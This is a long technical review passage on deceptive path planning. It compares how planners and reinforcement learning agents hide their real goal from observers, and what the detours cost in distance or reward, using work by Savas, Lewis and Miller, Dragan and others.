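Both approaches usually plan the whole route in advance, so the planner must start again if a new obstacle appears or the budget changes. Learning methods avoid some of this replanning. Fatemi and colleagues' agent can change its level of deception without further training, and *Deceptive Path Planning via Count-Based Reinforcement Learning under Specific Time Constraint* (2024) applies learning to journeys with a time limit.

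Fang and colleagues' 2026 planner needs no training because it looks only a few moves ahead. At each update, it lists the possible short sequences of moves and gives each a cost, which is a weighted sum of terms for progress towards the real goal and for deception, with optional terms for a time budget and for smooth movement. The planner then picks a sequence at random with probability proportional to e^(−λ × cost), so lower-cost sequences are more likely and a lower λ makes the choice more random. The agent carries out some or all of the moves, and the planner starts again from the new position. With four possible moves at each step and a lookahead of three, it compares at most 64 sequences, however large the map is.

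In the experiment with two agents, Fang and colleagues combined this weighted sum with a hard budget of 450 units for detours. Before each choice, the planner removes every joint move that would exceed the budget or leave too little energy to reach the goals. The weight on deception rises from 0.5 at the start to 15 when the team has used half the budget, then falls back to 0.5 as it uses the rest. When one agent needed four times as much energy to move as the other, the agent that needed less made the larger detours.

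Removing moves that would exceed the budget keeps the route within budget but doesn't make it the most deceptive one available. On the grid with the wide obstacle, for example, an agent with a budget of 22 moves needs all 8 of its spare moves to go round the left side. A planner that looks only three moves ahead can't evaluate the whole route. If the agent uses two spare moves to step left and back near the start, it no longer has enough left for that route and can only use the other six for more pacing.

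Fang and colleagues found that their method could produce a globally optimal path when they tested it against a planner that optimises the whole route by linear programming. They had tuned the method's settings and reduced its randomness for that test, so the result shows that short lookahead can be enough on a suitable map, but does not guarantee that it will be enough in general.

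## What can be guaranteed when travel times are uncertain?

A planner can check on a map whether a route is short enough for a convoy's fuel budget. But traffic can delay the convoy on any route, so the planner can at best guarantee that it will probably meet a deadline. Savas, Verginis and Topcu showed how to plan deceptive journeys with this kind of guarantee in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a 2021 preprint that appeared at a conference in 2022.

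The journey is modeled as a Markov decision process, in which each action can lead to several states, each with a known probability. Because the agent can't know in advance where its actions will take it, the planner produces a policy instead of a route. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

### An observer who expects some waste

The observer in this model expects the agent to save effort, but not perfectly. For each possible goal, she considers the policies most likely to reach it, and expects the one with the lowest average total of

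*cost of the move − α × randomness of the choice of move*

The randomness is the entropy of the choice. The parameter α sets how much waste the observer expects, and works roughly like the inverse of β in Ramírez and Geffner's method.

If the outcome of every move is certain, the observer gives each route a probability proportional to e^(−cost/α). Suppose each move costs 10. She then considers a route with two extra moves about 485 million times less likely than a shortest route if α is 1, but only about 7 times less likely if α is 10.

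Her probability for a goal *G* is then proportional to

*prior probability of G × e^((V(current place) − V(start)) / α)*

where *V* is a value calculated separately for each goal. With certain moves, *V* of a place is essentially α times the logarithm of the sum of e^(−cost/α) over all routes from there to *G*. (The paper prints the probability formula without the division by α, but its own formula for the expected policy requires it.) The formula is an approximation that works when the randomness of the moves has little effect on the agent's behaviour.

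As in the cost-difference formula, the result depends only on the start and the current place, so a planner can calculate it for the whole map beforehand. But this observer also considers the number of routes. In the earlier example with a third goal at (0,8), the short formula gives a three-way tie when the agent reaches (0,4). An observer with a very small α expects the agent to pick a shortest route at random. The only shortest route to (0,8) begins with four moves up, as do just 210 of the 3,003 shortest routes to (6,8). She therefore gives the third goal a probability of 88 per cent and each of the others 6 per cent, so a planner that relies on ties in the short formula would fail against her.

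Later papers have reused parts of this model. *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (2022) uses a maximum-entropy observer with teams of agents spread over several goals, and *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* uses the same two deception costs with observers who intervene.

### From visit counts to a policy

Every state the agent passes through adds a deception cost. For exaggeration, the cost is 1 plus the probability the observer assigns to the real goal, minus the probability she assigns to the most likely decoy. It ranges from 0, when she is certain of a decoy, to 2, when she is certain of the real goal. For ambiguity, the cost is the sum of the differences between the goals' probabilities, which is 0 when they are all equal. Among the policies that reach the real goal with the highest possible probability, the planner looks for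 the one with the lowest average total cost.

Searching through policies one by one would take far too long. Savas and colleagues instead give the planner one variable for each pair of a state and an action, which stands for the average number of times the agent takes that action in that state. If a gate opens on only half of all attempts, for example, an agent that keeps trying will make two attempts on average. The total deception cost is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by the cost of its state. The counts must meet two conditions:

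- Flow balance, the rule that makes the moves join up into a journey, holds on average.
- The average number of arrivals at the real goal equals the highest probability of reaching it under any policy.

The objective and both conditions are sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers, so this is a linear program, which standard solvers can solve efficiently even when it is large. The variables don't have to be whole numbers, unlike those in the model of Xu and colleagues. To turn the solution into a policy, the planner divides the average count for each action in a state by the total for that state. For example, if the agent turns left at a fork 0.6 times on average and right 0.4 times, it should turn left with a probability of 60 per cent.

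The second condition means that deception never reduces the agent's chance of reaching its goal. It also makes the planner so cautious that it will reject a highly deceptive road if taking it even slightly raises the risk of never arriving.

### Why one program is not enough

The first linear program can return a needlessly long journey because some states cost nothing. The next table shows exaggeration costs on the example grid with one decoy. The observer expects the agent to be perfectly efficient, so a square costs 1 if the observer finds both goals equally likely, 2 if the real goal seems more likely and 0 if the decoy does.

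| Route | Moves | Total exaggeration cost |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then up | 14 | 27 |
| Up the middle, then right | 14 | 19 |
| One column to the left, up, then right | 16 | 12 |
| To the square next to the decoy, then right | 24 | 12 |

The last two routes have the same cost, so the first program does not favor the shorter one. The agent could even circle on the decoy's side indefinitely without raising the cost. With the ambiguity cost, walking back and forth along the middle line would have zero cost.

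The planner therefore solves a second linear program, which keeps the two conditions, fixes the deception cost at the minimum from the first program, and minimises the total number of visits. On the grid, this selects the 16-move route. It also removes the detached loops that can appear in the model of Xu and colleagues, because every loop adds visits.

### The discount factor

The two programs return the shortest journey with the lowest deception cost, but a user may want the agent to take a longer detour. Savas and colleagues allow for this by multiplying each state's deception cost by γ^n, where γ is a discount factor above 0 and no greater than 1, and *n* is the smallest number of steps from the start to that state. With γ at 0.8, a state 10 steps away has about 11 per cent of its full cost, and a state 20 steps away has about 1 per cent.

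To see why this lengthens the route, suppose the agent can take either of two routes:

- The short one passes through five states, 1 to 5 steps from the start, each with a deception cost of 1.
- The long one passes through twelve states, 1 to 12 steps from the start, each with a cost of 0.5.

With γ at 1, the agent takes the short route because it costs 5 and the long one costs 6. With γ at 0.8, the agent takes the long route because its cost drops to 1.86, while the short route's drops only to 2.69.

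In an experiment on a small grid with obstacles, lowering γ from 1 to 0.8 made an exaggerating agent follow the decoy-first route of 2017. An ambiguous agent stayed at an equal horizontal distance from both goals for longer. But γ does not limit the journey's length, so a user with a fixed limit would have to try several values of γ or add the limit as a separate condition.

### How much waste the observer expects

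The same experiment varied α, with a cost of 10 per move and moves that always succeeded. With α at 1 or below, the exaggerating agent only had to avoid the squares on shortest routes to its real goal. The observer expected an efficient agent heading there to stay on those squares, so a small deviation misled her. With α at 5 and 6, the agent had to go closer to the decoy. With α at 20 or more, it took a shortest route, because the observer expected such random behaviour that no detour would have misled her.

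Savas and colleagues drew these routes but did not publish their lengths. A simplified calculation on the example grid gives a rough idea of the detour. It uses only the shortest route to each goal and finds how many columns to the left the agent must walk for the observer to give the decoy a probability of at least 90 per cent.

| α | Columns to the left | Moves | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 14% |
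| 10 | 2 | 18 | 29% |
| 20 | 3 | 20 | 43% |
| 50 | 6 | 26 | 86% |
| 60 | impossible | – | – |

On the same map and with the same goals, the cost of convincing the observer rises from 14 to 86 per cent as she becomes more tolerant of waste. If she tolerates even more waste, no square on the map would convince her.

In the full model, deception becomes pointless at a lower α, because the observer also considers roundabout routes. The entropy of a choice among four moves is at most 1.39, so once α is above about 7.2, the randomness term can outweigh the cost of a move. An agent that behaved as this observer expects would then gain by wandering, and the observer would learn very little from a step towards the decoy.

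A low extra cost can therefore mean either that the observer is easy to mislead or that trying to mislead her is hopeless. The 15 per cent figure from 2017 avoids this ambiguity because it depends only on how the recogniser ranks the goals, and in the simplified calculation α changes her confidence but not her ranking. However, a ranking is not enough to predict what an observer will do if she acts only when she is fairly sure.

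The planner also has to know α. If the agent plans for an α of 1 and walks one column to the left, but the observer's α is 50, the simplified formula gives the decoy a probability of only 60 per cent. Savas and colleagues tested their routes on people but left the effect of such errors to future work.

### A deadline in Manhattan

Maximizing the probability of reaching the goal doesn't limit when the agent arrives. To set a deadline, Savas and colleagues added elapsed time to the state, so being at a junction after 12 minutes is a different state from being there after 18. They tested this on Manhattan's road network with real speed data from Uber. They assumed that speeds follow a lognormal distribution, as is common in traffic research, and divided the resulting travel times into half-minute steps.

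The planner then had to make the agent reach its real goal by the deadline with a probability of at least 0.8. With a deadline of 30 minutes, the agent took a shortest route and did not deceive. With 40 minutes, it crossed to the other side of the network and headed towards the decoy before turning to its real goal.

Including time in the state lets the agent adapt its deception to the traffic, because the policy can send it on towards the decoy if it is early and straight to the real goal if it is late. But it also makes the linear programs much larger. With 30-second time steps, a network of 1,000 junctions would have up to 60,000 states over 30 minutes and 80,000 over 40. Halving the time step would double the number of states and roughly double the number of possible travel times for each street, so there would be about four times as many transitions. Savas and colleagues ran their experiments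 on a desktop computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, but they did not report the size of the Manhattan model or how long it took to solve.

The observer in this test was quite strict. Each move along a street cost 5 and α was 1, the same ratio as an α of 2 in the grid experiment. Since every street cost the same, she expected a route with few streets, which isn't always the quickest. A more tolerant observer might have required a longer detour than 40 minutes allowed.

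### What the 80 per cent covers

The 80 per cent guarantee depends on the accuracy of the traffic model. The state includes the agent's location and the time, but not how heavy the traffic has been, so the model treats the delay on each street as independent of earlier delays. In real traffic, one slow street is often followed by another.

Suppose a route has 20 streets that take 1.5 minutes each on average, with a standard deviation of half a minute. If the delays are independent, the agent has an 80 per cent chance of arriving within about 32 minutes. If they rise and fall together, its chance of meeting the same deadline is about 57 per cent.

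The promise also applies to the average over many journeys, which lets the planner deceive more. In the earlier convoy example with fuel for 25 kilometres, the best choice was route B, which is deceptive for 5 kilometres. If the limit applied only to the average distance, the convoy could choose at random between the 28-kilometre route C, which is deceptive for 20 kilometres, and the honest 20-kilometre route A, taking route C on five journeys out of eight. It would still travel 25 kilometres on average and would be deceptive for an average of 12.5, but it would run out of fuel on more than half of its journeys.

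A deadline that must be met with probability 0.8 allows the same kind of mixture, in which the agent sometimes takes a safe route and sometimes one that often makes it late. The model's time steps also end at the deadline, so the planner treats arriving a minute late the same as never arriving. A firm limit on the delay would require another condition.

### From two deadlines to a curve

In the Manhattan test, deception became possible at a deadline somewhere between 30 and 40 minutes. The test doesn't show whether 31 minutes would have been enough, or how much more deception each extra minute allowed. The 10-minute difference between the deadlines also doesn't measure how much travel time the deception added, since the shortest route may have met its deadline with time to spare. Solving the two programs for every half-minute from 30 to 40 could answer these questions and would take only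 21 runs.

Later planners control the trade-off in other ways. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) requires the agent to earn a minimum reward, set between the reward of random behaviour and the highest possible reward. Fatemi and colleagues avoid the linear programs, which need a complete model of the environment. In training, their agent loses a point if it exceeds its step limit, and it forfeits its rewards for deception if it fails to reach the goal in time. These penalties train the agent to arrive on time but do not guarantee that it will.

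Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, did vary the amount of deception in small steps, but for network defence rather than travel. They simulated a system of five agents, some real and some decoys, and an attacker who watches them to work out which are real. Their planner also uses visit counts, and its objective combines the system's reward with a weighted term for deception. Kim and colleagues proved that the share of reward lost is at most a constant times this weight, so a user can set the weight by deciding how much loss is acceptable.

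In one test, the planner only had to make the attacker pick any wrong agent. With one real agent and weights on deception of up to 0.3, an attacker using a neural network picked the real agent in all 100 runs. At 0.4 it never did, and the system still earned at least 98 per cent of its optimal reward. At 0.9 the attacker picked the real agent in 42 runs. Because deception did not rise steadily with its weight, testing only two weights could be very misleading.

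In the version with two real agents, the guaranteed bound allows a loss of about 33 per cent at a weight of 0.4, but the measured loss was below 2 per cent. One likely reason for the small loss is that the decoys' rewards were only 1 per cent of the real agents', so the planner could change the decoys' behaviour with little effect on the total. A single convoy has no decoy vehicles, so it has to use its own travel time to mislead the observer.

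## How much reward does a learning agent give up to deceive?

The planners described so far start with a map, or at least with the probability of every outcome. A reinforcement learning agent can start with neither. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty for each, and gradually learns a policy that earns as much as possible. Such an agent pays for deception in lost reward, which Kim and colleagues define as a share of the most it could have earned:

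*reward loss = (highest possible reward − reward of the deceptive policy) / highest possible reward*

Poor training also lowers an agent's reward, whether or not the agent deceives anyone. A measured loss of reward may therefore come from both deception and poor training.

### Reward functions instead of goals

In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) replace the list of possible goals with a list of possible reward functions, each of which assigns a reward to every outcome. One function is real and the others are decoys. In navigation, each function rewards reaching a different place, but the method also works for tasks without a single destination.

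The agent has Q-values for each reward function. A Q-value is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and acts optimally afterwards. The observer expects the agent to choose actions with high Q-values for its real reward function. To estimate her beliefs, Liu and colleagues take each action the agent chose and, for each reward function, subtract the Q-value of the best available action from the Q-value of the chosen one. The sum of these Q-differences is zero if every action so far was optimal for that reward function, and negative otherwise. If the observer initially considers every reward function equally likely, the probability she assigns to each one is proportional to e^(sum of its Q-differences).

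On a map where every move has a fixed cost, and if the agent values later rewards as much as immediate ones, the sum for each goal is

*optimal cost from the start − distance travelled − optimal cost from the current place*

The distance travelled cancels out, as before, so this observer ranks the goals exactly as the cost-difference formula does, and the radius of maximum probability still applies. For the real reward function, the sum also shows how much reward the agent has given up so far to deceive. A sum of −5 means it has given up 5 units.

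### One choice of action

The ambiguity model of Liu and colleagues considers only actions that make progress towards the real reward, and picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain, as measured by entropy. In the following example, with invented numbers, an agent stands at a junction, and all its earlier moves were optimal for all three reward functions.

| Action | Q-value, real | Q-value, decoy 1 | Q-value, decoy 2 | Observer's probabilities | Entropy |
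|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 90 | 82 | 77 | 84%, 11%, 4% | 0.76 |
| Left | 89 | 84 | 79 | 21%, 58%, 21% | 1.41 |
| Right | 88 | 81 | 80 | 11%, 4%, 84% | 0.76 |
| Back | 86 | 80 | 76 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.58 |

For the left turn, the Q-differences are −1, 0 and −1, so the probabilities are in the ratio 0.37 : 1 : 0.37. Going back is the most ambiguous action because it is 4 units worse than the best action for every reward function. But it leads away from the real goal, so the model excludes it and the agent turns left. By turning left, the agent gives up 1 unit of reward, the difference between 90 and 89.

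The model also drops a decoy from the entropy calculation once the agent's moves no longer make progress towards it. Without this rule, the agent in one of the paper's examples zigzagged repeatedly between the goals. (The printed formula for progress adds the Q-value of the first move, which would make almost any action count as progress when the goal pays a large reward. The paper's description in words matches the rule given here.)

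On the four-way grid from the earlier sections, every move that makes progress lies on a shortest route, so an agent using the ambiguity model would give up no reward. Liu and colleagues also allowed diagonal moves, so a step can bring the agent closer to its goal without being on a shortest route.

### Results with exact Q-values

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 40 navigation problems, each with three or five possible goals, on maps ranging from an open square to a set of rooms and corridors. The agent received a reward of 10,000 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each straight move and 1.41 for each diagonal move. They calculated the Q-values from the map, updating them until they stopped changing, so training errors had almost no effect.

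The ambiguity model was compared with an honest agent and with an "irrationality model", which gives weight to moves that make little sense for any of the goals. Each agent's score was the probability the recogniser gave the leading decoy minus the probability it gave the real goal, averaged over the route. The honest agent scored −0.24, the ambiguity model −0.16, a mildly irrational agent −0.13 and a strongly irrational one −0.009. All three deceptive agents did significantly better than the honest one, but every score was negative, so on average the recogniser still gave the real goal a higher probability than any decoy.

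The strongly irrational agent sometimes travelled more than four times the optimal distance. The ambiguity model took shorter routes than either irrational agent. Its routes were slightly longer with five goals than with three, because more decoys diverted it. Liu and colleagues published these distances only as a plot, but numbers are available from a later experiment on the same 40 problems.

Liu and colleagues also showed partial routes to 69 people, after warning them that the agent might hide its destination. After a quarter of the route, the participants' guesses were close to chance. With three goals and 75 per cent of the route shown, they identified the real goal slightly more often for the ambiguity model than for the honest agent, but the difference was under 3 percentage points and Liu and colleagues attributed it to noise. The deceptive agents did better with five goals. Early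 on, participants typically thought that even the honest agent was heading for a decoy, presumably because they expected a feint. When observers are suspicious, an agent may therefore achieve some of its early deception without giving up any reward.

### Learning without a map

Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found that the ambiguity model works badly when the agent learns its Q-values by trial and error. The model trains a separate learner for each reward function, and each learner mostly explores the direct route to its own goal. A deceptive route runs between those direct routes, through states that none of the learners has explored much. The Q-values there are inaccurate, so the agent picks actions that neither deceive the observer nor bring the agent closer to its goal.

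An alternative, the deceptive exploration ambiguity model (DEAM), trains the learners together. The agent follows the deceptive policy during training, and every learner learns from every move. The table shows averages over the 40 navigation problems, with extra costs calculated from the average path costs.

| Agent | Path cost | Extra cost | Average probability of real goal | Moves after last deceptive point |
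|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60.6 | – | 0.74 | 29.0 |
| Ambiguity model, exact Q-values | 69.7 | 15% | 0.65 | 21.8 |
| DEAM | 76.1 | 26% | 0.62 | 24.9 |
| Ambiguity model, learned Q-values | 124 | 105% | 0.61 | 80.0 |

With exact Q-values, ambiguity added 15 per cent to the distance travelled. The pruned routes of 2017 also added 15 per cent, but they had to deceive the recogniser at every checkpoint. Here, the extra distance lowered the average probability of the real goal by only 9 percentage points, and the agent still made about 22 moves after its last deceptive point.

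The recogniser assigned the real goal the lowest probability when observing the learned version of the ambiguity model, but only because that agent sometimes wandered off and never reached the goal. A lost agent can appear deceptive, so poor training can inflate both the deception score and the reward given up.

These failures also make the averages unstable. In their text, Lewis and Miller report path costs of 1.1 times the optimum for DEAM and 1.6 times for the learned ambiguity model, but the averages in their table give 1.26 and 2.05. The figures in the text may be medians, or averages of the ratios for each map. Elsewhere they report about 4 times the optimum for the learned ambiguity model after training. The ranking of the agents is more reliable than any of these figures.

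### The price of ambiguity and the cost of poor training

Lewis and Miller tested the ambiguity model with both exact and learned Q-values, so their results roughly separate the cost of deception from the cost of learning. The exact version cost 9.1 units more than the honest agent. Learning the Q-values by trial and error added 54.3 units, about 86 per cent of the learned version's total extra cost. The learned version had still not settled on a consistent route after 2.4 million practice moves on three-goal maps and 3 million on five-goal maps, so more practice might have removed some of this extra cost.

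For DEAM, the same subtraction gives 9.1 units for ambiguity and 6.4 for learning, but the difference in path cost between DEAM and the exact model was not statistically significant. Some of the 6.4 units may also come from DEAM's design, since it considers only one proposed action per reward function while the exact model considers every available move.

Even the 9.1 units may overstate how much reward an agent must give up to deceive. The exact model has accurate Q-values, but it picks the most ambiguous action one step at a time and never compares whole routes. A planner that compared them might find an equally deceptive route that gives up less reward. To measure the minimum loss, researchers would have to calculate the policy that gives up the least reward while reaching the same level of deception on the same maps, for example with the linear programs of Savas and colleagues. Neither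 Liu and colleagues nor Lewis and Miller did this.

In other settings, even the rough split is impossible. Lewis and Miller also tested agents that could move in any direction and at varying speeds, and DEAM's path costs were 38 per cent higher than the honest agent's. The exact method cannot handle continuous moves, so it is unknown how much of the 38 per cent was due to training. The same problem affects a second test by Liu and colleagues, in which agents learned approximate Q-values by playing Pacman. It also affects the path costs reported by Cao and colleagues, which include continual exploration.

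Lewis and Miller also repeated the pirate race of Nichols and colleagues. The pirate caught the honest agent in 64.5 per cent of runs, the exact ambiguity model in 57.1 per cent, DEAM in 54 per cent and the learned ambiguity model in 79.5 per cent. The learned ambiguity model was badly trained and would have escaped more often by acting honestly, because its detours gave the pirate time to overtake it.

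Well-trained agents wasted moves too. Some deceptive moves lowered the pirate's confidence in the real goal without changing which goal it ranked first, so it kept heading the right way. Others sent the pirate after a decoy that lay on its way to the real goal. In both cases the agent gave up reward to deceive and gained nothing, because its policy did not depend on the pirate's position.

### An adjustable bonus for deception

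Fatemi and colleagues build the trade-off into the reward. Their 2024 agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal and a deception bonus the first time it visits each place. To make its deception adjustable, they trained it with random step limits between the length of the shortest route and the length of the route via the decoy.

When allowed no extra steps, the agent took the shortest route to its goal, which suggests that it had learned the basic task well. On unfamiliar maps, Fatemi and colleagues let agents take routes up to 1.5 times as long as the shortest one, and all the exaggerating agents they show passed the decoy before turning to the real goal. They did not report how much longer these agents' routes actually were, or how well a recogniser did against them compared with an honest agent.

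The experiment does show one way in which training can waste distance. In the simulated forest, extra time made the ambiguous agent more deceptive only up to a point. After that, it added small bends to its route and arrived exactly at the time limit. Fatemi and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of training the agent to maximise reward, and their bonus for ambiguity supports the explanation. For each decoy it is

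*1 − |distance to the decoy − distance to the real goal| / distance between the two*

This is never negative, so the agent nearly always gains by visiting another new place before time runs out. The "1 +" in Xu and colleagues' objective has much the same effect.

A step limit caps how much reward the agent can lose. Other learning methods hide a reward function by adding random noise during training. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* argues that these methods have no built-in limit on lost reward, and that the expected reward varies widely as the noise increases.

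### Why the loss can look tiny

The percentage of reward an agent loses by deceiving depends heavily on how much reward the task gives for things deception doesn't affect. In Lewis and Miller's navigation problems, the reward for reaching the goal is 100. Ignoring discounting, the honest agent receives about 39.4 on average and the exact ambiguity model about 30.3, a loss of 23 per cent. If the goal reward were 10,000, as it was for Liu and colleagues, the same routes would mean a loss of 0.09 per cent. Deception raises the path cost by 15 per cent in both cases.

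In their 2025 network-defence simulation, Kim and colleagues calculated the policies from a complete model of the system, so the reward losses include no training error. When they aimed to make the attacker pick one particular decoy, a small weight on deception was enough in all 100 runs, and the system kept 99.95 per cent of its optimal reward. When they aimed to make one real agent and one decoy look equally important, the system kept 99.99 per cent, and the attacker still picked the real agent in 36 of 100 runs.

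But each real agent in that simulation receives 10 points per time step, before deductions for attacks and defensive actions, so the system would receive much of its reward under almost any sensible policy. The 0.05 per cent loss shows that deception reduced the system's total reward very little, but it can't be compared with a 15 per cent longer journey.

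## What does deception cost against people, learning observers and observers who intervene?

Most of the extra costs reported so far are for misleading an observer that never interferes with the journey and is either a formula or a network trained on honest routes. People, observers who learn from earlier journeys and observers who can close a road may be harder to mislead, or may change how useful a detour is. People fall for deceptive routes, but experiments have not shown how much extra distance is needed to mislead them. An agent that faces a learning observer has to keep changing its routes. If the observer can close roads, a detour can make the journey shorter.

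### How people hide where they are going

People who try to hide a destination tend to choose roundabout routes. In *Recognizing Deception in Trajectories* (2006), Jian, Matsuka and Nickerson asked 25 graduate students to draw routes from a starting point to one of three circles, with the other two as decoys. On some sheets the students drew the route they would normally take, and on others a route meant to hide the target. On layouts without obstacles, the normal routes were mostly straight lines, while the deceptive ones wandered across the sheet.

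Three researchers then checked the deceptive routes for 38 features, such as loops, U-turns and sudden turns. *Deceptive Path-Planning* calls these features strategies, but a single route can have many of them. On each of the four layouts with published figures, the researchers marked a first move away from the target in 72 to 80 per cent of their ratings. On the three layouts without obstacles, they marked a straight line to a decoy in 61 to 73 per cent of ratings and a route that used both decoys in 67 to 72 per cent.

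Jian and colleagues conclude that a route can reveal deceptive intent. The deceptive drawings looked different from the normal ones, but nobody had to tell them apart without knowing which was which, so the experiment doesn't show how often an observer would suspect an honest traveller. The researchers also found some drawings blatantly suspicious, perhaps because the students imagined the surveillance was intermittent.

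In the companion study *Towards deceptive intention*, Jian, Matsuka and colleagues (2006) asked 33 people to deceive an imaginary surveillance system. Most thought avoiding suspicion was more important than being deceitful. The standard recogniser doesn't treat odd movements as signs of deception, so a planner that uses it can add loops and sharp turns without being caught. Against a person, a short, ordinary-looking detour may work better than a long one.

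Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, asked six novices and a professional animator to design deceptive movements for a simple on-screen robot. The novices exaggerated in 67 per cent of cases, moving the robot towards a decoy before turning to the real goal. They switched back and forth between the goals in 14 per cent of cases and made both goals look equally likely in only about 5 per cent. Of the exaggerated routes, 71 per cent went round the far side of the decoy, although there was a shorter way past it.

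Dragan and colleagues then built a planner that starts with the direct route and adjusts it step by step to make the decoy seem more likely. Its observer model ranks the goals by the same kind of cost difference as the standard recogniser. When people watched the robot, the planned movements misled them significantly more than the direct one and almost as much as the animator's. Exaggeration worked better than switching or ambiguity. This is good evidence that a planner built around a cost-based observer can deceive people too.

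The study is less informative about how much extra effort deception takes. The planner looks for the most misleading movement without counting the robot's own effort. Its observer model also measures cost by squared speed added up over time, not by distance. If a robot covers a 15 per cent longer route at a steady speed in the same time, its cost on this measure rises by 32 per cent. The deception could also make people trust the robot less, especially when they thought it was intentional. Some people did not believe that a robot could deceive on purpose and found another explanation for its behaviour.

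### How often people guessed wrong

Savas and colleagues compared several planners in two online studies for *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. The first involved 320 people and a 9 by 9 grid with obstacles, a real goal and a distant decoy. There were four routes:

- the shortest route
- the decoy-first route of Masters and Sardina
- an exaggerated route from the planner of Dragan and colleagues
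- an exaggerated route from Savas and colleagues' own planner, which uses linear programs

Each person saw the first 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of one route, guessed the goal and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Twenty people judged each combination of route and cut-off point.

The decoy-first and linear-program routes misled people significantly more than the shortest route and the route from Dragan and colleagues' planner. People typically guessed wrong up to the halfway point on the decoy-first and linear-program routes, whereas the route from Dragan and colleagues' planner revealed the real goal after the first quarter. Overall, people guessed wrong ten times as often for the linear-program route as for the shortest route, and twice as often as for Dragan and colleagues' route.

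The factor of ten is less precise than it sounds. Eighty people saw each route, and at most all 80 can have been wrong about the linear-program route, so at most 8 were wrong about the shortest one. If the numbers were 40 and 4, for example, two more wrong guesses about the shortest route would have cut the factor to less than seven. The difference between the routes would still be much too large to put down to chance. (The main statistical test published for this study has the degrees of freedom of a test with three routes and 240 people. That was the design of the second study, so Savas and colleagues may have printed the wrong figures or left one route out of the test.)

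The second study involved 240 people, three routes and a map with four possible goals. The decoy-first strategy added no distance on this map, because the decoy it chose lay on the shortest route to the real goal. Its route misled people significantly less than the linear-program route did.

People in the second study also named the goal they thought second most likely. The linear-program route and the one from Dragan and colleagues' planner did not differ significantly on first guesses alone, but people were significantly more likely to miss the real goal with both guesses when they saw the linear-program route. This would matter if the observer could guard two places, because a route that makes one decoy look best but leaves the real goal a close second would no longer protect the agent.

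### What a person sees at the decoy

Masters and Sardina noted that passing a decoy without stopping shows a person, but not the recogniser, that the decoy isn't the agent's goal. Long detours therefore add less deception against people. On the example grid, the 26-move route through the decoy deceives the recogniser for 20 moves, and the 16-move route one column to the left deceives it for 10. A person with only two goals to choose from would rule out the decoy after 14 moves on the longer route, and might do so after 9 moves on the shorter one, when the agent turned away from the decoy. The 10 extra moves on the longer route therefore add 10 moves of deception against the recogniser but only 5 against the person.

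This assumes that a person would believe the decoy was the real goal when the agent was just one column off the middle line. People might need a clearer sign, and nobody has tested these routes on them.

Savas and colleagues published no route lengths for either of their studies, so neither relates wrong guesses to extra cost. The cut-off points don't show the cost either, because a 50 per cent cut could leave 20 moves of a 40-move route or 10 moves of a 20-move route. In the drawing experiments by Jian and colleagues, no human observers guessed the target.

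The closest estimate of how much further an agent must travel to deceive people comes from the ambiguity model in the previous section, which made routes 15 per cent longer on average. With three possible goals, the extra distance apparently did not help deceive people late in the journey, although the route lengths and people's guesses come from different experiments. Researchers could measure the trade-off directly by showing people routes of 14, 16, 18 and 20 moves on the same map and counting the wrong guesses for each.

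### An observer who learns from earlier journeys

An observer who sees the agent repeatedly would probably adapt, as Masters and Sardina expected. On the example grid, suppose an agent always starts by moving one column left when its goal is on the right. After a few journeys, an observer who learns where the agent ended up will read a step to the left as a sign that it is going right, so the 2 extra moves will reveal the goal.

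The ambiguous route up the middle gives her no such sign, so exaggeration is likely to lose its value faster than ambiguity. Dragan and colleagues similarly found that the strategy that worked best on people in a single encounter was no longer effective when the robot had to deceive them repeatedly.

Cao and colleagues studied this problem in simulation in 2026. Before the test, they trained the observer, a neural network, on shortest routes. Each journey then had four steps:

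1. The agent travels to its goal.
2. The observer sees the first 40 to 60 per cent of the route and gives each of the five possible goals a probability.
3. The agent learns what those probabilities were and adjusts its policy.
4. The observer learns the whole route and the real goal, and updates its network.

An agent that adjusts its policy only after each journey always lags behind an observer that is also learning, because the observer has changed by the next journey. Cao and colleagues call this adaptation lag and try to reduce it by learning at two levels. At the lower level, the agent changes its policy after every journey. At the upper level, it changes the policy from which the next round of adjustments will start, and it does this after every two journeys. The aim is a starting policy that will still lead to deception after both the agent and the observer have updated a few times.

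In theory, the upper level accounts for how the agent's routes will change the observer. But to save computing time, the program that Cao and colleagues ran leaves out some of the second-order terms, which describe how one adjustment affects the next, so it is unclear how much the agent anticipated those changes. The upper level did help in some way when it ran after every two journeys, but when it ran after every journey, the agent did about as badly as one without it. Waiting for too many journeys also made the results slightly worse, because the agent adapted too slowly.

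### How long a fixed strategy lasts

Over 400 journeys, every older method became steadily less deceptive, including the ambiguity model with its largely fixed path. By the last journey, the observer identified the real goal early in the route under every older method, while the two-level planner still kept the probability the observer gave it low for most of the way. Cao and colleagues plotted the decline but did not report how many journeys it took for a fixed strategy to lose, say, half its effect.

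Another experiment tested agents and observers after 50, 200 and 400 journeys in a version of the pirate race. The pirate caught every agent more often as the observer gained experience. It caught the two-level agent least often, and that agent's losses rose most slowly. They still rose, so the new method delays the observer's success but doesn't prevent it.

Cao and colleagues give no figure for the slightly longer routes of the new planner, but the agent's rewards show how much it was willing to pay. It received 100 points for reaching its goal and lost 1 for each straight move. Its bonus for deception was

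*(1 − the observer's probability for the real goal) × reward for reaching the goal*

Lowering that probability from 60 to 20 per cent earned the agent 40 points, enough to offset the points lost on 40 extra straight moves if later rewards count as much as immediate ones. The agent could have made large detours but apparently did not need to.

One likely reason is that the observer made its prediction after seeing only about half the route. Hiding the goal for longer might cost more, since extra distance is mostly needed later in a journey.

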